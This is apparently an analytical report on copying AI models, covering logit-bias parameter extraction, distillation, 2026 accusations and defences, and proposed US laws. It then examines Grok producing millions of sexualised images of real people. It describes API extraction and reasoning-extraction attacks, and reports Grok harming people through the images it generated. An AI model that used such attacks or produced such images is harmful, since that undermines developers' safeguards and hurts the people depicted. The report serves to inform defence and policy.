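Before a model picks the next token, it reduces the text so far to a list of *h* numbers. Developers often keep *h*, the hidden width, secret because it gives a clue to the model's size. The last layer turns the *h* numbers into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. One version of LLaMA, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

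Imagine a tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its last layer takes two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives the four tokens the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores:

| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Scores the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5, −1 |

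The third row of scores is twice the first plus three times the second. Every new row will also be a combination of the first two, however many prompts the attacker sends, because each row's scores come from just two hidden numbers. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be combined to produce all the rest. Here the rank is two, which is the hidden width.

With a real model, rounding errors keep any row from being an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. The values are large for the real directions and drop sharply where only rounding error remains. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method estimated a width of 2,047.

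Commercial APIs did not return all the scores. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities, a rescaled version of the scores, for only the five most likely tokens. But it also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers steer the model's output by raising or lowering the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could use this setting to bring other tokens into the top five, correct for the known adjustment and gradually reconstruct the whole list of scores.

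With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models. Finding the width of two older ones, ada and babbage, cost $1 and $2, and recovering the entire last layer cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the width cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked them not to publish those for GPT-3.5.

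Even a complete last layer is a small part of a model. The recovered numbers also differ from the originals by an unknown mixing of the hidden coordinates, which queries alone cannot resolve. Carlini and colleagues knew of no obvious way to reach deeper layers and saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. Although their result falls far short of stealing GPT-3.5, it is important because it disproved the assumption that a production API reveals no exact parameters.

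OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence in the paper is to forbid requests that use both logit bias and log probabilities, which would raise the attack's cost about tenfold. Hiding the probabilities is not enough if logit bias remains, because an attacker can measure how much bias makes each token the most likely output. Removing logit bias would stop these attacks but would also take a useful feature from honest customers.

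### Training a student on a teacher's answers

A distiller trains one model, called the student, on the answers of the original, called the teacher, without trying to recover any of the teacher's parameters. The student can have a different size and architecture, and its weights will not match the teacher's.

In the simplest version, the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Let *x* be a prompt, *y* the teacher's answer and *y*_t the token at position *t* in that answer. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make this total as small as possible:

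*L*(θ) = − Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log *p*_θ(*y*_t | *x*, *y*_<t)

Here *p*_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. If this probability is 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises it to 0.8, the penalty falls to about 0.22. The formula adds up these penalties over every token of every answer.

A teacher that reveals its probabilities is more informative. The penalty at each position then covers every token *v* in the vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's own probability *p*_T:

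− Σ_v *p*_T(*v*) log *p*_θ(*v*)

Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "large" 60% of the time and "big" 35% of the time. A distiller who can see the probabilities learns about both options at once, but a single text answer shows only one of them. Over many answers, "large" and "big" will turn up in about those proportions, and the average penalty will approach the one calculated from the full probabilities. Hiding the probabilities therefore slows distillation but doesn't prevent it.

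A student can learn more from step-by-step reasoning than from a final answer alone. If it sees only that 17 × 24 = 408, it has very little to learn from and might simply memorise the answer. The steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 each give it a training target, so it can learn a method that also works on other numbers. Anthropic describes prompts that asked its model, Claude, to write out the reasoning behind a finished response. That reasoning need not match how Claude had reached the answer, but it could still teach a student a method that works.

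Graded answers work differently, because the student writes its own attempts and the teacher only scores them. Training then adjusts the student to earn a higher average score:

*J*(θ) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* written by the student

The score *r* ranks the student's own attempts, so training can correct mistakes that never appear in the teacher's text. The student could surpass the teacher on tasks where judging an answer is easier than producing one, but it can also learn to exploit the teacher's grading errors. Anthropic says that one of the campaigns it detected used Claude for this kind of grading, and that distillers also use models to generate tasks for training students.

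### How much ability passes to the student?

Under good conditions, a student model can acquire much of its teacher's skill at a particular kind of task. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 72.6% on a US mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, scored 47%.

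DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its full reasoning, which an outsider may not get. Mathematics also suits distillation because software can check final answers and discard bad examples. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports much less success with students trained on ChatGPT's conversations. The students picked up ChatGPT's style more readily than its knowledge. Human raters liked their answers, but in tests the students improved little or not at all on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

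The two results are compatible. A student tends to learn what its examples cover, and it does better if it starts from a strong model. This makes it hard to say how much a commercial rival has gained from copying, and the number of answers it copied is a poor measure. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* supports sanctions but acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily measure the gain, which probably varies with the ability copied and how well the rival uses the data.

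### Does safety training pass to the student?

The training formula rewards the student only for matching the answers the distiller has collected. If a distiller gathers a million answers about programming, hardly any will show the teacher refusing to help with a weapon, and the distiller can delete any that do. The student then has no examples of these refusals to learn from. This supports Anthropic's view that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

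A student model that starts with its own safeguards can also lose some of them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that further training, even on ordinary, harmless examples, made models that already refused harmful requests more willing to comply with them. Just Security also writes that research suggests distillation can erode safety training, though it does not name the studies in its text.

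A distilled model can still have safeguards if the company making it keeps the teacher's refusals in the training data or adds safety training afterwards. The risk is that this decision is left to a company that has already broken the teacher model's terms of use. Anyone who wants to know how a particular copy behaves has to test it.

### What each route demands of the defender

A developer can protect its weights by controlling which people and systems can access them, and RAND's security levels are most helpful for this. Staff and suppliers need only narrow access, and API customers need no access to the files. Tighter controls make research slower and more expensive, but they need not make the model's answers worse.

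Parameter extraction depends on numerical detail that most customers never look at. A developer can round the probabilities, return fewer of them or restrict unusual combinations of settings. These changes mainly affect the few customers who use those features.

A developer can withhold much less to prevent distillation. It can hide the model's reasoning and probabilities, which makes the answers less useful for training another model. RAND's SL3 also includes a limit on the number of answers per login, but a distiller can spread the questions over many accounts. US agencies allege copying on this scale from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Even perfect security around the weights would not prevent distillation, because the student model learns from the same correct, well-explained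 answers that honest customers pay for.

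## How much copying has been found, and what has been done about it?

Most of the evidence of unauthorised distillation is in the logs of the companies whose models supplied the answers, and outsiders can check very little of it. During 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accusations based on what they had seen, and US agencies added their own. The accusers allege that the copying involved tens of millions of exchanges, and they blame Chinese companies for most of them.

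### The accusations in order

In a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek used "obfuscated methods" to get around its defences. Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. OpenAI also complained in the memo about Chinese university laboratories.

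Google reported in the same week that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

On 23 February, Anthropic published a much larger figure. It said three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its report divides the exchanges as follows:

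| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Grounds for blaming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other answers; politically safe replies | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding and computer vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Account data, technical infrastructure and timing |

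In June, Anthropic linked 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in their joint advisory of 8 September. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

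Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, begun in the first week of July, to extract the hidden reasoning that the company's models leave out of their final answers. The operators manipulated the models' interactions and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases.

Adding these numbers would not give a total for the year. The agencies' count includes Claude, so it may overlap with Anthropic's. Some accusers count prompts, while others count exchanges or tokens, and one exchange might be a single line or a long piece of software.

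### A few hundred exchanges per account

Dividing Anthropic's figures by the number of accounts gives surprisingly ordinary usage:

| Accusation | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 | About 1,150 |

If each account had been active for two months, these averages would be about 11 and 19 exchanges a day. A programmer using an AI coding tool can easily exceed that, so a limit low enough to stop the average copying account would also stop many paying customers.

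Usage probably varied a lot between accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If there were fewer than 1,000 of them, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, and the remaining accounts averaged fewer than 600.

Lowering the limit on exchanges per account would mostly force a copier to open more accounts. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would take 13,000 accounts at 1,000 exchanges each, or 26,000 at 500 each. If an account cost $20, the extra 13,000 would cost $260,000, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

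Copiers can also use accounts that others have opened. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but proxy services resell access to it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Defenders therefore look for links between accounts. Besides repeated prompts, these can include shared payment methods and coordinated timing, both of which Anthropic found in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek.

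### How good is the evidence?

Investigators can see directly from logs like these that accounts are working together. They have to rely more on inference to identify who controls the accounts, because a proxy service may stand between the customer and the model. They would usually need evidence from inside a company to prove that it trained a particular model on the answers.

Anthropic's case against MiniMax comes closest to covering all of this. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But the NSA, CISA and FBI write that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. Some of the 13 million exchanges could therefore have come from employees getting help with their code, which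 would still break Anthropic's ban on use from China but would not be distillation.

Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. It has not published the network addresses or account data behind those attributions. It has good reasons to withhold them, since they could expose customers' details and teach copiers what to avoid. But the public then has to rely on the word of companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

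OpenAI's account of the July campaign has the same weakness. The company linked a core group of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for this, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

The joint advisory should carry more weight, because intelligence agencies have sources that companies lack. Unfortunately, its most specific claims contain a problem with dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those US models existed:

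| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, too early for it to have learned from GPT-5, but continued to release models under the V3 name until December, and V3.2 could have learned from everything in the table. Even so, DeepSeek could not have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because Anthropic did not release it until the end of September, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

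MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, a later version of M2 might explain this. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI had released that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to query it.

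These mistakes do not show that the companies did no copying. DeepSeek could have copied GPT-4o for its first R1 and newer models for later products. But the lists are not reliable enough to show which US model contributed to which Chinese one. Anyone who wants to use them for that, including in a sanctions decision, should ask the agencies for the underlying records.

### China's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

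China rejects the accusations. In April its embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the US had no factual or legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral technique, eSecurity Planet reports.

The ministry is right that distillation is a neutral technique, and the US agencies also call it legitimate and useful. But the accusation is about how the accused companies got access, and a general defence of distillation does not explain thousands of accounts under false names. The complaint about missing facts is harder to dismiss while the logs remain private. The accusing companies allege a breach of their terms, which is normally a matter of contract, and it is less clear which other laws apply.

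Many people outside China have a different objection, which is that US developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission. The Decoder treats Google's and OpenAI's complaints about data theft as ironic. Johnson (2026) notes in an October article, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that US AI companies face several lawsuits over this from media organisations, artists and other creators.

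The objection has some force against the word "theft". A company that defends training on a newspaper's articles without a licence will find it awkward to argue that training on a chatbot's answers is theft. The objection has less force against the complaint about false accounts, because a distiller who opens one has agreed to terms under an invented identity. It does not weaken the safety argument, because if copies do lose safeguards against helping with weapons, the public has a reason to care however the original developer got its data.

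### How much did the copying help?

Nobody outside the accused companies has published a reliable estimate of how much of their models' ability came from distillation. The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central, and say it made development much faster and cheaper. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published a few months earlier, supports action against the copiers but is more cautious about distillation's role. It concludes that the campaigns' persistence shows they were valuable, but that the public record does not show how central distillation was to any one company.

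The advisory describes what the companies allegedly collected but does not measure how much their models gained from it. Measuring that gain properly would mean comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied answers and one without. Only the company that holds the data could easily do that.

The number of exchanges can understate how useful Claude was to DeepSeek. The 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's report, and less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1. But DeepSeek used some of its exchanges with Claude to grade answers, and good grading standards can be useful for far more questions than it took to obtain them. DeepSeek may also have collected much more from other US companies.

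The agencies call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The criticism is fair if DeepSeek did acquire data that way, but the agencies don't offer a corrected figure. Pat Harrigan, a Republican member of Congress, told Johnson that copying lets China stay six to 12 months behind the US for 5 to 10% of the spending. Johnson's article gives no calculation to support Harrigan's estimate.

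Copying might also become less useful. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, argues that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as US companies get better at stopping distillation, Axios reports. A company that depends on answers from another company's models would need new answers for each generation of models, but in the meantime it could use what it had already copied to build its own skills and data.

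### Banning accounts and checking identities

OpenAI now bans whole networks of connected accounts, sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article about a report OpenAI published in November. OpenAI says it wants to limit how much material copiers get, raise their costs and slow them down. That is more realistic than stopping them altogether, because they replace lost accounts so quickly.

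The number of bans is a poor measure of how well a company is preventing copying. A company could ban more accounts because its detection has improved, because there is more copying, or because copiers are spreading the same work over more accounts. A better measure would be how much useful data a copier gets per dollar, but that is much harder for the company to observe.

Banning a whole network can also hurt people who never copied anything. Proxy services mix distillers' traffic with other customers' traffic, so an ordinary programmer may share payment details or a network address with a copier. Many of these customers also break the rules by using a reseller to get around a regional ban, but that is a different offence from training a rival model.

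Identity checks are meant to stop false accounts earlier. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because copiers often used these categories to get access. They exist for people who might otherwise struggle to get access, so the extra paperwork also falls on students and small research groups. Some honest students may give up, and the checks may still not stop a well-funded copier who can hire someone with genuine documents.

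The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They suggest watching for accounts that use their maximum allowance from the first day, or use far more than an individual subscription would normally support. These signs are useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but a start-up with an urgent deadline could show them too.

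### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning and hides the full version. According to 新智元, OpenAI tested whether this makes copying harder by training two copies of the same student model on output from a teacher at the level of its Astra models. One learned from the full reasoning, and the other from the summaries and final answers that customers see. The student trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

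This is good evidence that hiding the reasoning makes the answers less useful to a copier, at least for that kind of work. It doesn't show that summaries are safe to reveal, because the comparison is with full reasoning, not with a student model that received nothing. Hiding the reasoning also only protects it if users can't get the model to reveal it, which the operators of the July campaign tried to do. OpenAI has since used six AI models to attack its defences, while models in the GPT-6.2 family had to classify requests as ordinary questions or attempts to collect reasoning.

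Anthropic made further changes in October. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a function called "preserved thinking" stops customers from altering a conversation's history. Anthropic also separated its models more strictly from one another.

This secrecy disadvantages honest users. Customers who can't see the full reasoning have less information for checking an answer that looks wrong, and safety researchers have less material for studying how the model behaves. Locking the conversation history may also inconvenience developers whose software edits it for harmless reasons, such as removing an outdated document. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for most everyday uses, but independent safety researchers need some other way to study the model, such as supervised access to the full reasoning.

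### Altering answers to suspected copiers

The agencies recommend a more aggressive measure, which is to subtly change the answers that suspected copiers receive so that they are worse as training material. For example, a programming answer might still be correct but leave out the explanation that would teach a student model the method. Anthropic says it is developing similar safeguards that should not affect legitimate customers.

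That condition is hard to meet because the company must first decide who is legitimate. As in the search for hostile web pages, even a low false alarm rate can produce many mistakes. If a service had 10 million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would alter the answers it gives to 10,000 innocent customers.

A customer wrongly given slightly worse answers may never find out, and could rely on them in a medical study or a security audit, whereas a wrongly banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that copiers run their own quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so altered answers could fool honest customers more often than copiers.

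Leaving detail out of an answer is much less dangerous than adding errors, and a company could restrict even these omissions to accounts with several independent signs of copying. If it wants customers to keep trusting its answers, it should also tell them that it uses this defence and let them challenge it.

### Sharing evidence between competitors

A copier that uses several AI services leaves only part of the evidence with each, as the intruders in the Mexican breach did. The agencies say Chinese companies spread their requests across services like this and automatically switch to another route when blocked. The agencies recommend that developers, cloud platforms and the resellers that combine several models compare what they see.

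Some of this happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One company might send the others the technical signature of a group of fraudulent accounts so they can look for it in their own logs. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that the companies shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

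Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors that could harm customers. If three leading AI companies decide together whom to refuse service, they could shut out a legitimate rival as easily as a company that copies their models. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of security information, but each arrangement would need its own legal analysis, and cautious company lawyers will slow the process.

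The US government has cleared up this kind of uncertainty before. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote protections into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, the Just Security author's organisation, has asked for similar guidance on distillation.

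A sensible rule would let companies exchange signs of fraud but not prices, product plans or general customer lists. It would also let each company decide for itself whether to close an account. Otherwise one company's mistake could cut an innocent customer off from all the leading models.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, that committed the US government to helping developers. According to ASIS International and Just Security, the government would share information about foreign campaigns, help companies coordinate, develop defensive practices with them and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

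The first three commitments directly address the scattered evidence. The fourth was only a promise to look at options, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI companies. Events have so far supported that view. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any of the accused on the Entity List over distillation. Exporters need a licence to send specified American goods and technology to companies on that list.

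### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

A bill in the House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would create a formal process for handling accusations of model copying. As introduced, it would give the State Department 180 days to assess which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied fraudulent accounts for them. The department would publish the attackers' names. A committee of agencies would then vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property in the US.

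The bill's definition of an attack starts with someone extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The person must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms of service that forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

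Officials could infer the person's purpose from the number and timing of the questions, their focus on particular abilities, or the use of coordinated accounts.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (何映辰, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA, reports criticism of the third condition on the grounds that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. A company could therefore change what counts as an attack under federal law by rewriting its terms. The article recommends requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

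That change would fix a real problem. As introduced, the bill could cover a foreign academic who uses an account in their own name, breaks the terms by training a small model on the answers and publishes the results. The academic wouldn't need to work in China or Russia, because the definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. An American company that did the same would fall outside the definition. The sanctions are optional, and officials would be unlikely to freeze an academic's property, but being on a public list of attackers could do a lot of damage by itself.

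何映辰 also reports concern that the list would require too little evidence and depend too heavily on what AI companies disclose. The article suggests publishing a summary of the evidence for each name. The date problems in the September advisory support this suggestion, since a summary would give the accused and independent experts a chance to catch such errors. The article also calls for explicit protection for open models and safety research.

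Sanctions would also affect American companies. Just Security expects that cloud providers would have to screen customers more carefully, and that companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models would face difficult legal questions. It still favours the bill, partly because optional sanctions give the president something to bargain with. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the work would cost $35 million through 2031 and require the equivalent of five full-time employees. It expects the sanctions to affect very few additional people and companies.

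Despite headlines about its "passing", the bill has only cleared a House committee, according to congressional records. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 22 April to send it to the full House. In June, Huizenga proposed adding its text to a larger bill in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), though filing an amendment does not mean that the House adopted it. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the act on 15 November. It still needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

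### The AI Cyber Defense Act

Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides announced a second, milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October 2026. Johnson reports that it would direct NIST to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would also create a group of government and industry experts to work on using AI to defend critical infrastructure. In late October the bill still had the whole legislative process ahead of it.

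Voluntary standards could help smaller developers that lack detection teams like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though they would carry no penalties. They could also set limits on the defences, for instance by recommending when a company may alter the answers it gives a customer. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers depend on.

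## How much deepfake abuse is there, and who is harmed?

Deepfake abuse leaves no central record, unlike suspected model copying, which an AI developer can investigate by counting the questions in its own logs. Deepfakes come from many tools and often circulate in private, so researchers survey possible victims, count reports to hotlines and police, or sample what a website has published. Some of these methods count people and others count files, reports or dollars, so the results can't meaningfully be added together.

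### Sexual images of adults

In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. They found that 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes and 1.8% admitted to such abuse. The victim figure leaves out people who don't know that a fake of them exists. It may well be higher now, because the survey dates from 2023, when the tools were harder to use.

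Flynn and colleagues, in *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (2022), found a much higher rate, about 14%, in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. But they asked about any digitally altered sexual image, including ordinary photo editing, and about threats to share one.

Another approach is to count what a website hosts. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites academic research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The site closed in 2025, but the best-documented case of such abuse began that December on a mainstream social network.

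### What Grok allowed

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok came to produce sexual images of real people. In July 2025, xAI improved Grok's image editing so that an edited picture kept the original person's face. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

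Users could also tag @Grok in a reply to a post and ask it to alter the photograph. Grok posted the result in the same thread, where anyone could see it, including the person in the photograph. Someone who wanted to humiliate a stranger no longer needed a separate nudification tool or a way to distribute the image.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues report that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds over nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Many users had asked it to undress women or children.

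### How researchers reached three million

Three groups estimated how much of this was sexual: Conger and colleagues at the New York Times; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse; and the research group AI Forensics, whose results Computer Weekly summarises.

| Group | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
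| CCDH | A random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |

The Times used one AI model to find women in the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. Applying the 41% to all 4.4 million images gave an estimate of 1.8 million sexual images of women.

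CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 Grok images it sampled as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made about 4.6 million images in that period, so at the same rate about 3 million would be sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

If CCDH classified the images correctly, the 95% margin of error on the 3 million estimate is about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on just 101 images, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

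The estimate depends more on how "sexualised" is defined than on sampling error. CCDH counted people in revealing clothes such as swimwear as well as those in sexual positions, so its total includes many images that are not nude and may not be illegal. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH also did not assess whether people had consented. The evidence therefore supports an estimate of about 3 million *sexualised* images, of which an unknown but probably large share were made without consent.

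The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, drops that distinction and calls all 3 million images non-consensual. A second entry, *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026), attributes a finding of "millions" to Canada's privacy commissioner, who had expressly taken no position on the number. Both entries cover the same events, so anyone counting entries would count the episode twice.

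The estimates leave out whatever people made privately on Grok's app and website, as well as sexual deepfakes that X users made with other tools. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that this problem goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked the non-profit AlgorithmWatch's research into it.

### How X and xAI responded

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December. That day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. xAI introduced the main restrictions 11 days later, on 8 January. It limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying users and tried to block sexual edits of identifiable people. It says it extended the block to the rest of Grok on 14 January.

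The restrictions had a clear effect on the public account, where AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen to about 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the private versions, Grok's app and website, still let users generate sexual content. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still there.

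X told the commissioner in March that its changes had cut Grok's violations by about half, but did not give the original number. It had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar count for its own app and website.

X and xAI also argued that users were responsible for the images because users had written the requests. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. That reasoning is persuasive, especially since the companies, unlike the people in the photographs, could change what the tool produced.

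### What regulators concluded

| Authority | Law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal privacy law | Found in June that X and xAI broke the law; matter unresolved |
| Amsterdam District Court | Civil case, preliminary ruling | Ordered a ban in March, with penalties for breaking it |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Investigation open; no final decision |
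| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation open |

Canada's commissioner made the most detailed finding, concluding that the companies needed express consent from the people shown and had no process for getting it. In its risk assessment, xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not considered that large numbers of users might make them. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend the image generator, but agreed to annual independent audits of their safeguards. The commissioner cannot impose fines or issue orders, and going to court is "lengthy" and "expensive", as he says in IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

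A Dutch court prohibited Grok from generating images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok while it could still do so. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to a maximum of €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January but decided three weeks later that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October, Ofcom moved to the decision phase and narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that investigators found Grok still generated sexualised images even when the user said the person had not consented. Ofcom must let X respond to any provisional decision before making a final one.

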